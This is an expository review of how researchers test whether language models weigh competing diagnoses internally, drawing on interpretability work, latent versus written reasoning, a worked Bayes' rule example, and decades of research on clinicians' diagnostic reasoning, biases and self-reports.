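# Testing whether language models weigh competing hypotheses internally, using clinical diagnosis

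## What it would mean for a model to consider several diagnoses at once

Large language models learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. People now give them descriptions of patients and ask what is wrong, and the answers are often right, but how the models arrive at them is much less clear. A model may represent several possible diagnoses internally, weigh them against the findings, and then generate a question whose answer would help distinguish them. Or it may settle on one diagnosis almost at once and produce the reasons afterwards. Both processes can produce the same text, so researchers also examine the models' internal computation, track the questions they generate, and test whether changing the evidence changes the answer. This work draws on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and on a much older literature about how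 doctors think.

### From text to internal states to a next word

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current numbers and adds the result back in. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step roughly like this:

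state after layer n = state after layer n−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers at the end of a case description can reflect a fever mentioned in its first line. The feed-forward update works on each token's numbers separately. The list of numbers at a given layer and token is the model's internal state at that point. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the list is 1,536 numbers long.

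After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

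During this process the model does hold something like a set of candidates, though they are candidates for the next word. Lombardo and colleagues trained a simple map for each layer that estimates the model's final prediction from the intermediate state, and applied it to eight models from two open families, Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, both first released in 2024. In the early layers, the states carried several possible next tokens at once. Over those layers, the share of positions where the eventual top token already ranked first rose from 20% to 35%. Over the middle layers, which make up more than half the total, it rose to about 56% as one token pulled ahead of the rest.

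So the architecture can represent several candidates at once, but the result shows little more than that. The measurements are correlational, the test material was general web text, papers and code, and most of the competing tokens were presumably ordinary words. A next-word probability is also a poor measure of a belief about a patient. A model that splits its probability between "pneumonia" and "community-acquired" may represent only one disease, which it could start writing in two ways.

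### Reasoning on the page and reasoning off it

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought. Each written token goes back in as input, so a model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes this as passing results through the output, which the model would otherwise have to compress into its internal states in a single pass through the layers. Latent reasoning is the computation in the internal states that never appears in the text. A model that writes out its steps still does latent computation to produce each token.

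In September 2026, Subramani illustrated latent reasoning by asking two OpenAI models chained questions and telling them to answer immediately. One question asked for a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. To answer, a model has to identify the grain, take its first three letters, find a first name that fits and then recall the physicist's surname. GPT-6 Astra got it right in all 20 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, and OpenAI's usage records showed no hidden written reasoning for either.

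Astra became less accurate as the chain of steps got longer. Another question led from a capital city to its airport, then to the inventor the airport is named after, to the number of letters in that name, and from that number to a chemical element. Astra was always right when the question named the city, Belgrade. It was right 70% of the time when it had to identify Belgrade from the Danube, 62% when it also had to identify the Danube from the city of Ulm, and 20% when it also had to identify Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

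Other estimates of how much models can do without writing out their reasoning are more modest, partly because the models are older. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, can solve about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes when the model isn't allowed to write any reasoning. Weighing three diagnoses against one finding probably takes a person about that long. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal states before the written reasoning began and found little precise planning of later steps; the models mostly moved ahead one step at a time. If that holds for diagnosis, a model could weigh the evidence in front of it without having planned its questions in advance.

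The picture of a single pass through the layers may be out of date for some systems. Raschka discusses reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers more than once before producing a word. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Anthropic says it has found a small internal workspace in its Claude models that holds and manipulates ideas without putting them into words.

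To study latent reasoning on its own, researchers have to prevent the model from writing out its reasoning, because telling it not to is unreliable. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. Nothing prevented this in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed. For the most accurate model in their study, written reasoning seemed to raise accuracy by 2.7 percentage points when they requested a direct answer, and by 16.0 when they forced one.

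Writing more text also gives a model more computation, regardless of the text's content. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites experiments in which meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit of written steps on some tasks. Wang therefore wants researchers to distinguish the content of the written steps from the internal states that carry a model's intermediate commitments, and both from the amount of computation. Wang interprets the evidence as suggesting that the internal states usually matter most, but offers this as a working hypothesis and grants that few of the experiments hold the amount of computation fixed.

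### What a differential diagnosis is, and why it makes a good test

A differential diagnosis is the set of diagnoses that are still possible for a patient, ideally with a weight on each. Each candidate diagnosis is a hypothesis about what is wrong. In *The Curious Language Model*, Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025) describe the clinician as starting with an implicit probability distribution over plausible diagnoses, gathering information to tell them apart, and updating the distribution after each result. The clinician commits to the leading candidate once it is likely enough.

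Diagnosis is much better suited than crosswords or arithmetic to testing whether a model weighs competing hypotheses. The possible diagnoses have names, so a researcher knows what to look for inside the model. The evidence arrives in stages, and the model should reconsider how likely each diagnosis is as it does. Someone also has to choose which questions to ask, and poor choices are easy to notice because tests take time and money.

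Clinical cases also usually get an answer eventually, but that answer isn't always reliable. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. No single gold standard covered such a mixture of conditions, so panels of two specialists agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 cases. More senior panels then reviewed 20 cases in which the specialists and the models disagreed most, and they tended to side with the models. Any errors in the reference diagnoses will affect the results of a test that scores models against them.

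According to Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, people can keep only about four or five candidate diagnoses in mind at a time. Clinicians also sometimes fix on an early impression or stop looking too soon. Greengrass says AI systems can hold far more hypotheses at once, but for language models this is a conjecture about what they could do, and it is not yet known whether they do it.

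### One patient, three candidates

Suppose a patient has exactly one of three conditions, A, B or C. Before any further findings, A has a probability of 60%, B of 30% and C of 10%. Two findings are available. Finding 1 occurs in 90% of patients with A, 80% of those with B and 70% of those with C. Finding 2 occurs in 70%, 10% and 30%, respectively.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of A once a finding has turned up. In the notation, P(A | finding) means the probability of A given the finding:

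P(A | finding) = P(finding | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(finding | A) × P(A) + P(finding | B) × P(B) + P(finding | C) × P(C)]

The top line is the share of all such patients who have A and also show the finding. The bracket is the share who show the finding for any reason. For finding 1 this comes to

0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.54 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.64

and for finding 2 to

0.7 × 0.6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.42 ÷ 0.48 = 0.875

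The same rule covers B and C, and the case in which the finding is absent.

| Candidate | At the start | Finding 1 present | Finding 1 absent | Finding 2 present | Finding 2 absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 40% | 87.5% | 35% |
| B | 30% | 28% | 40% | 6.25% | 52% |
| C | 10% | 8% | 20% | 6.25% | 13% |

Finding 1 is more typical of A than finding 2 is, since nine in ten patients with A have it, but it is nearly useless as support for A because most patients with B and C have it too. Each finding changes the odds between A and B by the ratio of its frequencies in the two diseases, which is 90 to 80 for finding 1 and 70 to 10 for finding 2. A system that only matched the patient against a textbook picture of A would wrongly treat finding 1 as the stronger evidence. If finding 2 is absent, B becomes more likely than A, and a system already committed to A would miss this.

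The absence of finding 1 would also change the probabilities of the diagnoses considerably, but only 15% of such patients lack it. Judging a question before asking it therefore means averaging over its possible answers, and expected information gain is the standard measure for that.

The order of the findings should not change the final probability of A. If the two findings occur independently among patients with the same condition, that probability is about 89% after seeing both.

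### Why a correct diagnosis does not settle the matter

Models now match or beat physicians on many written cases. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the records of 76 emergency patients to o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024. At triage, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two attending physicians.

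Very different processes can produce a high score, however. For the invented patient, a system that always answers "A" will be right six times in ten without considering anything. A physician writing as allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects to another result from the same paper, a median score of 89% for the model o1-preview against 34% for physicians on questions about managing patients. The scoring sheet adds up points over 22 items and subtracts none for excess or wrong tests, so a long list scores well whether or not the model has sorted it. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports less favorable evidence from a study of 21 models by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, which found a wide gap between how well the models reached a final diagnosis and how well they reasoned towards one.

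### Four claims that often run together

"The model considered several diagnoses" can mean at least four things:

1. The candidates are present internally. The model's internal states carry information about A, B and C, including the ones it will not name.
2. The evidence sets their weights. When a finding comes in, the internal standing of each candidate shifts in roughly the direction Bayes' rule requires.
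3. The weighted candidates drive the next action. The model asks about finding 2 because B is still a serious rival to A.
4. The stated rationale reports them. The reasons the model writes down describe the candidates and weights that actually produced its answer.

Any of these can hold while another fails. A model's internal states might contain information about B simply because the symptoms and the disease appear together so often in medical text. If that information stayed equally strong whatever finding 2 showed, B would be present but not weighted. Even a weight that changes correctly might have no effect on the model's behaviour. Wang considers it only suggestive evidence when a researcher can read something out of the internal states, and stronger evidence when changing those states changes the behaviour.

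Good questions do not establish the third claim either. A model may generate a question about finding 2 because that question usually comes next in the consultations it was trained on. If so, it would generate the same question even for a patient for whom B was never a plausible diagnosis.

A model's written reasons are the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to misread, because medical notes are full of phrases like "B is less likely" and a model can produce one whether or not B played any part in its diagnosis. The opposite also happens. Wang cites work in which a model's internal states represented a situation accurately while its output was wrong about it. Even explicit probabilities don't show whether a model weighed the diagnoses internally. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview for probabilities before and after a test result on five primary-care cases, and on one of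 them, about reduced blood flow to the heart, its estimates after the test were substantially better than those of clinicians. That takes real skill, but a model that writes "64%" for the invented patient may have weighed A against B and C internally or may have done the calculation in its written answer.

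## How clinicians reach a diagnosis, and why they sometimes miss it

A physician who names the right disease may have weighed several candidates, or may have recognised one at a glance and supplied the reasons later. The same uncertainty applies to language models. Psychologists began studying how physicians reach a diagnosis in the early 1970s, and the people who now test language models have borrowed many of their methods and most of their vocabulary. They have also inherited unresolved disputes about how often experts weigh alternatives at all, and whether the well-known reasoning errors explain many diagnostic errors.

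### A few hypotheses, formed early

Groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University in Canada began by watching experienced clinicians and students diagnose standardised patients, who are people trained to act out a particular illness. The Michigan State group asked the clinicians to think aloud during the consultation, while the McMaster group showed them a video of it afterwards and asked what they had been thinking. According to *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), both groups found that clinicians had several diagnoses in mind within a few minutes and gathered the rest of their information to rule these in or out. This way of diagnosing became known as the hypothetico-deductive method. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka published the Michigan State work as *Medical Problem Solving* in 1978.

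In this account, doctors form hypotheses first, then use them to decide what to ask and look for. If the patient has pneumonia, there should be a fever and crackling sounds in the chest, so the doctor checks for them. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, describe this as a guided search for the findings that should be present if the hypothesis is true.

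Doctors in ordinary practice reasoned in much the same way. Barrows and colleagues sent simulated patients to 18 family physicians and 19 general internists chosen at random. *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice* reports that, across 62 consultations, the doctors consistently formed several hypotheses early and used them to direct their questions, instead of working through a routine list. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) describes 119 primary care visits in which physicians came up with the correct hypothesis from the patient's main complaint alone in 78% of cases, and from the rest of the history in another 16%. The physical examination and quick laboratory tests did more to eliminate alternatives than to suggest the right answer.

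The literature is vague about how many hypotheses doctors hold. Elstein and Schwarz write of "a limited number", and Schmidt and Mamede, in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, of "one or a few". The difference between one and a few matters here because a doctor with a single hypothesis can test it but has nothing to weigh it against. Greengrass mentions four or five candidates, a figure inferred from the general limits of working memory rather than from a count of what doctors had in mind.

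A bigger problem for the account was that students formed hypotheses early and tested them just as experienced physicians did. Norman says the experts' hypotheses were better, but not more numerous or quicker, and that the accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. Success on one case also only weakly predicted success on the next, with typical correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. If there were a general skill of weighing hypotheses, people who had it should have done well on most cases. In *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, Sprafka (1973) told some of 30 medical students to form hypotheses early and others to wait until the end. The timing and number of hypotheses made little difference.

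Knowledge of the particular disease seemed to matter much more, both for thinking of the right diagnosis and for ruling out the others. Joseph and Patel compared clinicians who knew a lot about the field a case came from with clinicians who knew less. Both groups picked out the relevant findings and came up with accurate hypotheses, but the less knowledgeable clinicians could not tell the alternatives apart well enough to eliminate any.

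Some researchers doubted that clinicians' early ideas were hypotheses. Barrows and Tamblyn had written that diagnoses "pop" into a clinician's head within moments of meeting the patient. In a 1985 critique quoted in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, Christine McGuire said this sounded more like matching the patient to a template. Allal, in a dissertation from Michigan State itself, similarly concluded that the main mechanism appeared to be associative retrieval, in which the findings bring a disease to mind, rather than a search guided by strategy.

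### Scripts and remembered patients

In 1990 Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen proposed that doctors develop different kinds of knowledge as they gain experience. Students start with the mechanisms of disease. They then build illness scripts, which are story-like accounts of a typical case, and eventually add memories of individual patients they have seen. A script for gout might describe a middle-aged man who wakes in the night with one hot, swollen, extremely painful joint and has had an attack or two before, with no symptoms in between. A doctor with this script can recognise the next such patient without listing the causes of joint pain. The script concordance test, a type of exam, grew out of the same idea.

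Experiments suggest that clinicians diagnose partly by recalling earlier patients. Norman describes a study in which medical residents learned to read electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. During training, half of them saw a heart attack tracing attributed to a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw one attributed to an 80-year-old woman. Later, all of them saw an ambiguous tracing from another 55-year-old banker, which actually showed a fault in how the heart conducts electrical signals. Although a patient's occupation is irrelevant to this diagnosis, accuracy was 23% among residents who had seen the earlier banker, compared with 46% among the others. In dermatology, visual resemblance to an earlier case raised residents' accuracy by about 40%.

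On this view a doctor may well consider only one hypothesis, since a single close match is enough. But Norman doesn't treat recognition as a complete alternative to hypothesis testing. He suggests that doctors often form their early hypotheses by recalling a similar patient, except for rare diseases where they have no earlier patient to recall. Recognition would then supply the hypotheses, and how much the doctor tests them would be a separate matter.

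In a study by Coderre and colleagues that Norman reviews, recognising a pattern was associated with ten times greater success than testing hypotheses. The comparison is hard to interpret because people recognise the cases they know and resort to testing hypotheses when they are unsure. Experiments find much smaller effects. When researchers told some students to diagnose skin conditions by overall pattern and others to identify the features carefully first, the two groups were equally accurate. Students who began with the pattern and then checked the features systematically did about 10% better.

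Norman also warns that showing experts have more of some kind of knowledge than novices doesn't show that they use it to diagnose. Experts probably know more about everything in their field, including mechanisms, probabilities, and typical and unusual cases.

Elstein himself moved a long way towards the recognition account. By 2002 he and Schwarz thought it likely that experienced physicians test hypotheses only in difficult cases and otherwise rely mostly on pattern recognition or direct retrieval from memory. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, from October 2026, similarly describes most diagnosis in general practice as intuitive, with some evidence that some clinicians test hypotheses in complex cases. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the accounts harder to test against each other. Whether a case is difficult depends on what the particular doctor knows,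 so no single list of hard cases would be valid for every doctor. Norman also says nobody knows how an expert notices that a case doesn't fit the pattern and needs more thought.

### Fast recognition and slow checking

In *A universal model of diagnostic reasoning* (2009), the emergency physician Pat Croskerry applied dual-process theory to diagnosis. The theory divides thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. In Croskerry's model, doctors use System 1 when they recognise a patient's presentation and System 2 when they don't. System 2 can also check or overrule a fast answer, though a doctor in a hurry may let the fast answer overrule the slow one. Repeated practice turns slow work into fast work, and Croskerry uses this to explain the difference between novices and experts.

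The model is a synthesis of existing psychology and is not based on new observations of doctors at work. It doesn't specify how many hypotheses a doctor considers, though fast recognition may produce only one and slow analysis would normally compare several. It can also fit almost any result, because a quick correct diagnosis counts as recognition and a quick wrong one counts as a failure to check.

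Some evidence supports the theory's claim that checking helps. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, specialists and trainees in kidney medicine improved when they went back over their first hypotheses analytically, though no single way of analysing them worked best for everybody. The claim that fast thinking causes errors has held up less well, because later work found that slow thinking produces many errors too.

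The two-system theory of human reasoning doesn't imply that the slow system (System 2) is the one people can see into, or that the fast system (System 1) holds only one idea. This limits the analogy between System 1 and a language model's latent reasoning, and between System 2 and its written reasoning.

### Questions that fail to separate the candidates

A doctor considering two diseases should ask about findings that are common in one and rare in the other. Wolf, Gruppen and Billi discussed a rule for this in 1985, the competing-hypotheses heuristic. A doctor who knows how often a finding occurs in one disease should next find out how often it occurs in the other. For the invented patient from earlier, a doctor who knows how common finding 1 is in A should look up how common it is in B. If the doctor instead looks up finding 2 in A and learns that it is common there too, both figures seem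 to favour A, but the doctor still can't tell A from B. Psychologists call such information pseudodiagnostic.

In *Information Gathering and Integration as Sources of Error in Diagnostic Decision Making*, Gruppen, Wolf and Billi (1991) ran two experiments comparing physicians' performance when they had to select a limited amount of information and when they received all of it. The physicians frequently failed to select the most useful information, but their diagnoses largely agreed with those from a formal calculation using the same data. If that result is typical, doctors are better at using evidence than at selecting it, and a test that supplies the complete case will not measure the weaker skill.

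Elstein and Schwarz are more critical of how doctors use evidence. They report that clinicians who receive findings one at a time revise their probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires. They also report that clinicians give later information in a case more weight than earlier information, although the order shouldn't matter. This order effect counts against the view that clinicians usually err by clinging to a first impression.

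Doctors' first impressions affect which questions they ask. In *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues had 90 British family physicians carry out simulated consultations online while talking to a researcher on the phone. Three of the six patients could have had cancer, though without the usual alarm symptoms. The first impression influenced the final diagnosis, and the number of cancer-related questions the doctors asked accounted for 28% of the total effect, according to *Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Early Cancers*, a conference abstract of the study. The rest must have had another explanation, perhaps how the doctors interpreted the answers.

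Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, gave 84 family physicians a patient whose symptoms fitted either a heart problem or a pulled muscle. The heart problem could be fatal, so a careful doctor should at least have considered it. Forty-seven physicians (56%) named only a pulled muscle, and 45 of those sent the patient home with painkillers. They had asked for less information and spent less time than the physicians who diagnosed a heart problem. When the researchers later went through the case with 52 participants, those who had named only a pulled muscle played down important clues that those who had diagnosed a heart problem treated as evidence of heart trouble. Most of the physicians were fairly or very certain of their diagnosis.

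The physicians in *Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality* mostly looked for support for their first hypothesis. Contrary information came from patients or colleagues, never from the physicians' own enquiries, and the physicians tried to explain it away before they considered another diagnosis. Doctors may have good reasons not to look for alternatives. One paediatrician said the clinic would never finish its day if doctors kept thinking about differential diagnosis. Looking for support can also be a good way to test a hypothesis. A doctor who asks about a finding in the hope of confirming diagnosis A is asking the right question if the finding's absence would make diagnosis B more likely than A.

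### How far doctors bend new evidence

It is hard to tell from a consultation whether a doctor has misread a clue or disagrees with the researcher about what it means. In *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (2012), Kostopoulou, Keenan and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing how physicians rated the same clues when they were diagnosing a case and when they were not. They gave 102 physicians three cases, each with two possible diagnoses, such as diabetes or depression in a patient with fatigue. Each case opened with information that favoured one diagnosis. The physicians then saw a series of neutral clues, one at a time, and rated how far each favoured either diagnosis on a 21-point scale. A control group of 36 other physicians rated the same clues in random order, outside any case. The study measured distortion as the difference between the two groups' ratings.

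Physicians interpreted the neutral clues as favouring whichever diagnosis they already thought more likely, and they did so more when they believed in that diagnosis more strongly. The effect was modest, averaging about 1.0 points among those with more than ten years in practice and 1.8 among the rest. In the third case, the neutral clues were followed by clues that opposed the opening information. Of the physicians who had initially favoured the diagnosis the opening information supported, 56% stayed with it, and those who distorted the clues more were more likely to stay.

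That 56% is only slightly above the half or so expected if physicians had ignored the order of the clues completely. The opposing clues were the same ones that opened the case for physicians steered towards the other diagnosis, so by the end everyone had seen the same information in a different order. The same researchers later repeated the procedure with two new samples of family physicians, who rated each clue separately for the two diagnoses. These physicians mostly underrated the support for the rival diagnosis, by about one point on an 11-point scale, and hardly inflated the support for the leading one. At the end, only about a third favoured the original diagnosis, and just over half had switched to the other.

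There is decent evidence that a leading diagnosis influences how doctors interpret new clues, but much weaker evidence that they usually keep it when it is directly challenged. A study that reported only how often a language model kept its first diagnosis would be similarly hard to interpret, because keeping it is sometimes correct.

### Four names for going wrong

The medical literature has names for dozens of reasoning errors. Four of them come up again and again in tests of language models.

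Anchoring is giving too much weight to an early impression when later evidence counts against it. In an example from Columbia University, a patient begins the interview by complaining of abdominal pain, so the doctor suspects a gut problem. The patient mentions claudication, leg pain on walking caused by poor blood flow, only at the end. This symptom suggests an aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of an artery, but the doctor discounts it because it doesn't fit a gut problem.

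Premature closure occurs when a clinician stops considering other diagnoses before the evidence justifies it. For example, a doctor hears a wheeze in a breathless patient, diagnoses asthma and never considers heart failure, which can also cause wheezing. The doctor can make this mistake without misjudging any evidence about the heart, because they never looked for any.

*A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* describes confirmation bias as a tendency to look for evidence that supports a diagnosis "rather than look for disconfirming evidence to refute it". For example, a doctor who suspects migraine might ask about nausea and flashing lights but not whether the headache came on within seconds, which would point to bleeding around the brain. Psychologists often study this bias with Wason's rule-discovery task, in which people try to guess the rule behind sets of numbers.

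Search satisficing occurs when a clinician stops looking after finding one problem. For example, an X-ray of a child who has fallen shows a broken wrist, and nobody examines the elbow, which is also broken. This error differs from premature closure in that the diagnosis of the wrist is correct.

These biases are easier to tell apart by definition than in real cases. The doctor who missed the aneurysm anchored on a gut problem, but the same error could equally be described as settling on a diagnosis too early or looking only for confirming evidence. Norman (2026) notes in *The stories the data can tell* that attempts to show that reviewers agree on which biases are present in a case have failed.

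That is a serious problem for the best-known study of why diagnoses go wrong. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. They found faults in the doctors' thinking in 74% of the cases and faults in the system around them, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, in 65%, so many cases had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon. These figures are widely quoted, and *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* also reports that around 75% of errors involve faulty reasoning. Perhaps 10% to 15% of diagnoses are wrong.

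Graber and colleagues may have counted few knowledge errors partly because such errors are hard to see. They started from cases they knew had gone wrong and worked backwards. A doctor who failed to think of heart failure can leave much the same record as one who thought of it but didn't know which findings would reveal it, so it is easy to label both cases "premature closure".

### Bias or missing knowledge

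An experiment can do better, because the researcher controls what evidence each person sees and when. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases based on real patients. Each case had three versions: one without a misleading feature, one with it at the beginning and one with it at the end. Each student saw every case once, with four cases in each version. In one case, a lawyer with cirrhosis had pain in the upper abdomen, a history of heavy drinking and an enlarged, irregular liver. The misleading feature was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, which might suggest that the cancer had returned.

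The researchers recorded students' reading time per word as well as their answers, to distinguish two explanations of how such a feature leads to errors. Students should read the rest of the case faster if the feature makes them settle on a diagnosis early, but slower if it makes diagnoses compete in their minds.

| Misleading feature | Mean accuracy (0 to 1) | Chose a diagnosis the feature suggested | Seconds per word |
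|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.49 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 33% | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.46 |

The feature clearly misled the students wherever it appeared. Students who met it early also read about 11% faster than students who never met it, which fits premature closure and counts against a prolonged competition between diagnoses. Al Essa and colleagues call this the first direct measurement of premature closure, though they admit that students who kept reading only to confirm their first idea might also speed up. The instructions also encouraged premature closure by telling students to imagine a busy emergency room, work as fast as possible and bear in mind that the first impression is often correct.

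The effect of position is less certain. Students were less accurate when the feature came at the beginning than at the end, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in how often the feature led them to the wrong diagnosis was not significant either. Reading times were also similar, at 0.44 and 0.46 seconds per word.

Norman's reply, published in August 2026, argues that to a student the misleading feature is one more piece of clinical information. A computer program that applied Bayes' rule to the cases would also give the wrong diagnosis a higher probability once the feature appeared, and nobody would call it biased. Norman reports using AI to run this calculation on the cirrhosis case and getting that result. The program's answer would be the same whether the feature came early or late, so bias should show up as an order effect, which is small in this experiment.

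Norman's argument doesn't fully excuse the students, since the patient still had cirrhosis and the rest of the evidence pointed to it. Whether one extra clue should change the answer depends on how strongly the reader thinks the other findings support cirrhosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the misleading feature favours the wrong diagnosis by 3 to 1. A reader who knows what an irregular liver and the other signs mean might start with odds of 20 to 1 for cirrhosis and end at 20 to 3, still well in favour of it. A reader who barely understands those signs might start at 2 to 1 and end at 2 to 3, preferring the wrong answer. Both updated correctly on the feature, and they reached different answers only because one knew more about the liver.

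Al Essa and colleagues also lean towards explaining diagnostic errors by a lack of knowledge. They think premature closure results from doctors' confidence in an early wrong idea, and they argue that bias has no effect on physicians who know enough about the diseases involved. Their own students were still in preclinical training and knew rather little, scoring only 0.27 even with nothing to mislead them. But *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, which pools five experiments with 265 residents, found a similar effect in more advanced trainees. In the one experiment that used misleading features, residents were significantly less accurate on cases that contained them.

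The most direct evidence concerns availability bias, the tendency to choose a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* divided 62 physicians into two equal groups according to how well they knew the findings that tell similar diseases apart. The physicians dealt with one set of cases and later saw others that looked similar but had different causes. Overall, exposure to the first set of diseases did not make them give those diagnoses more often. The physicians with weaker knowledge made more mistakes than the others, but only on the cases where the earlier exposure could mislead them. Bias and missing knowledge seem to work together here, with a recent case bringing the wrong diagnosis to mind and the physician lacking the knowledge to reject it. The "immunising" study therefore tried teaching physicians the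 distinguishing findings.

Norman finds little evidence that teaching people to recognise particular biases reduces diagnostic errors. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did the most to popularise the subject, was also pessimistic, because he thought education barely changes fast, intuitive thinking. Changing what the doctor has to consider seems more promising. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, cite evidence that physicians become more accurate when they receive a list of possible diagnoses at the start of a consultation. The list might make them less committed to their first idea, or it might just remind them of a disease they would not have thought of.

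The dispute means that a model's wrong answer after a misleading clue has at least three possible causes. The model may have stopped considering alternatives, it may lack the knowledge to tell them apart, or it may have weighed an ambiguous case correctly. Moving the clue within the case without changing it helps separate the first cause from the other two, because under those two the answer should stay the same.

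### What clinicians can report about their own thinking

Much of the early evidence on hypothesis testing came from asking doctors what they were thinking. If their answers were wrong, some of that evidence is unreliable. Reference works describe recognition as something doctors can't observe in themselves. *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (Mandell, 2024), for example, calls it a "subconscious integration of patient data with prior experience".

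Nisbett and Wilson made the general case against such reports in 1977. In one demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the process that produced a judgement, and that they explain the judgement with a plausible theory about why anyone would make it, without realising it.

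The residents who read the banker's electrocardiogram resemble the shoppers. Nobody would defend a diagnosis by citing the patient's job, and Norman takes the result as a sign that the process was not open to critical reflection. If the residents had written down their reasons, they would presumably have described the shape of the tracing.

Think-aloud reports are more reliable than explanations given later. A doctor who says "could be the heart" during a consultation is reporting a thought as it occurs, whereas in McMaster's video method and the interviews about the pulled muscle, doctors reconstructed their thoughts after they knew what they had decided. The doctors who diagnosed a pulled muscle may have dismissed the heart clues at the time, or only when someone asked, to make their account consistent. Even think-aloud reports leave out whatever brought the heart to mind, and giving them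 can alter the thinking that follows. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, had 50 family physicians think aloud while rating clues, to check whether the rating scales were changing the distortion they were supposed to measure.

A correct explanation doesn't show how someone reached a diagnosis. In *Guessing right*, 148 medical students worked through cases and explained their diagnoses. They reached the correct diagnosis 1,135 times, and the researchers found wrong reasons behind only 80 of those diagnoses (7%), half of them because the student didn't understand how the disease works. This suggests that the students mostly knew the relevant medicine, but the researchers couldn't check whether the explanations matched the students' actual thinking. A student who recognised heart failure from a remembered patient, then wrote down the textbook signs,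 would have been counted as having the right reasons.

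## Three views of what a model does when it diagnoses

A language model may give sound reasons for a correct diagnosis without having used them to reach it. Researchers have three broad views of how models reach a diagnosis. The internal-weighing view holds that the model keeps several candidate diagnoses active in its internal states, and that these influence what it asks and concludes. The early-commitment view holds that it settles on one diagnosis quickly and seldom reconsiders. The explicit-structure view holds that a model weighs candidates reliably only when they are written out in text or tracked by a separate program.

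These labels are not the researchers' own, and few researchers state a general theory of how models diagnose. Most ran a particular study and added a few paragraphs on what might explain the results.

### Several candidates active at once

The medical evidence for internal weighing comes mainly from the AI company Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. In one case, features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, were active alongside features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, and suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the question the model asked. The researchers call this a "proof of concept" and their case studies in general "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is.

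Lindsey and colleagues base their broader argument partly on poetry. They had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" both became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They conclude that the model was considering several alternatives, although they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. If diagnosis works the same way, a disease that the model never names could still affect what it asks.

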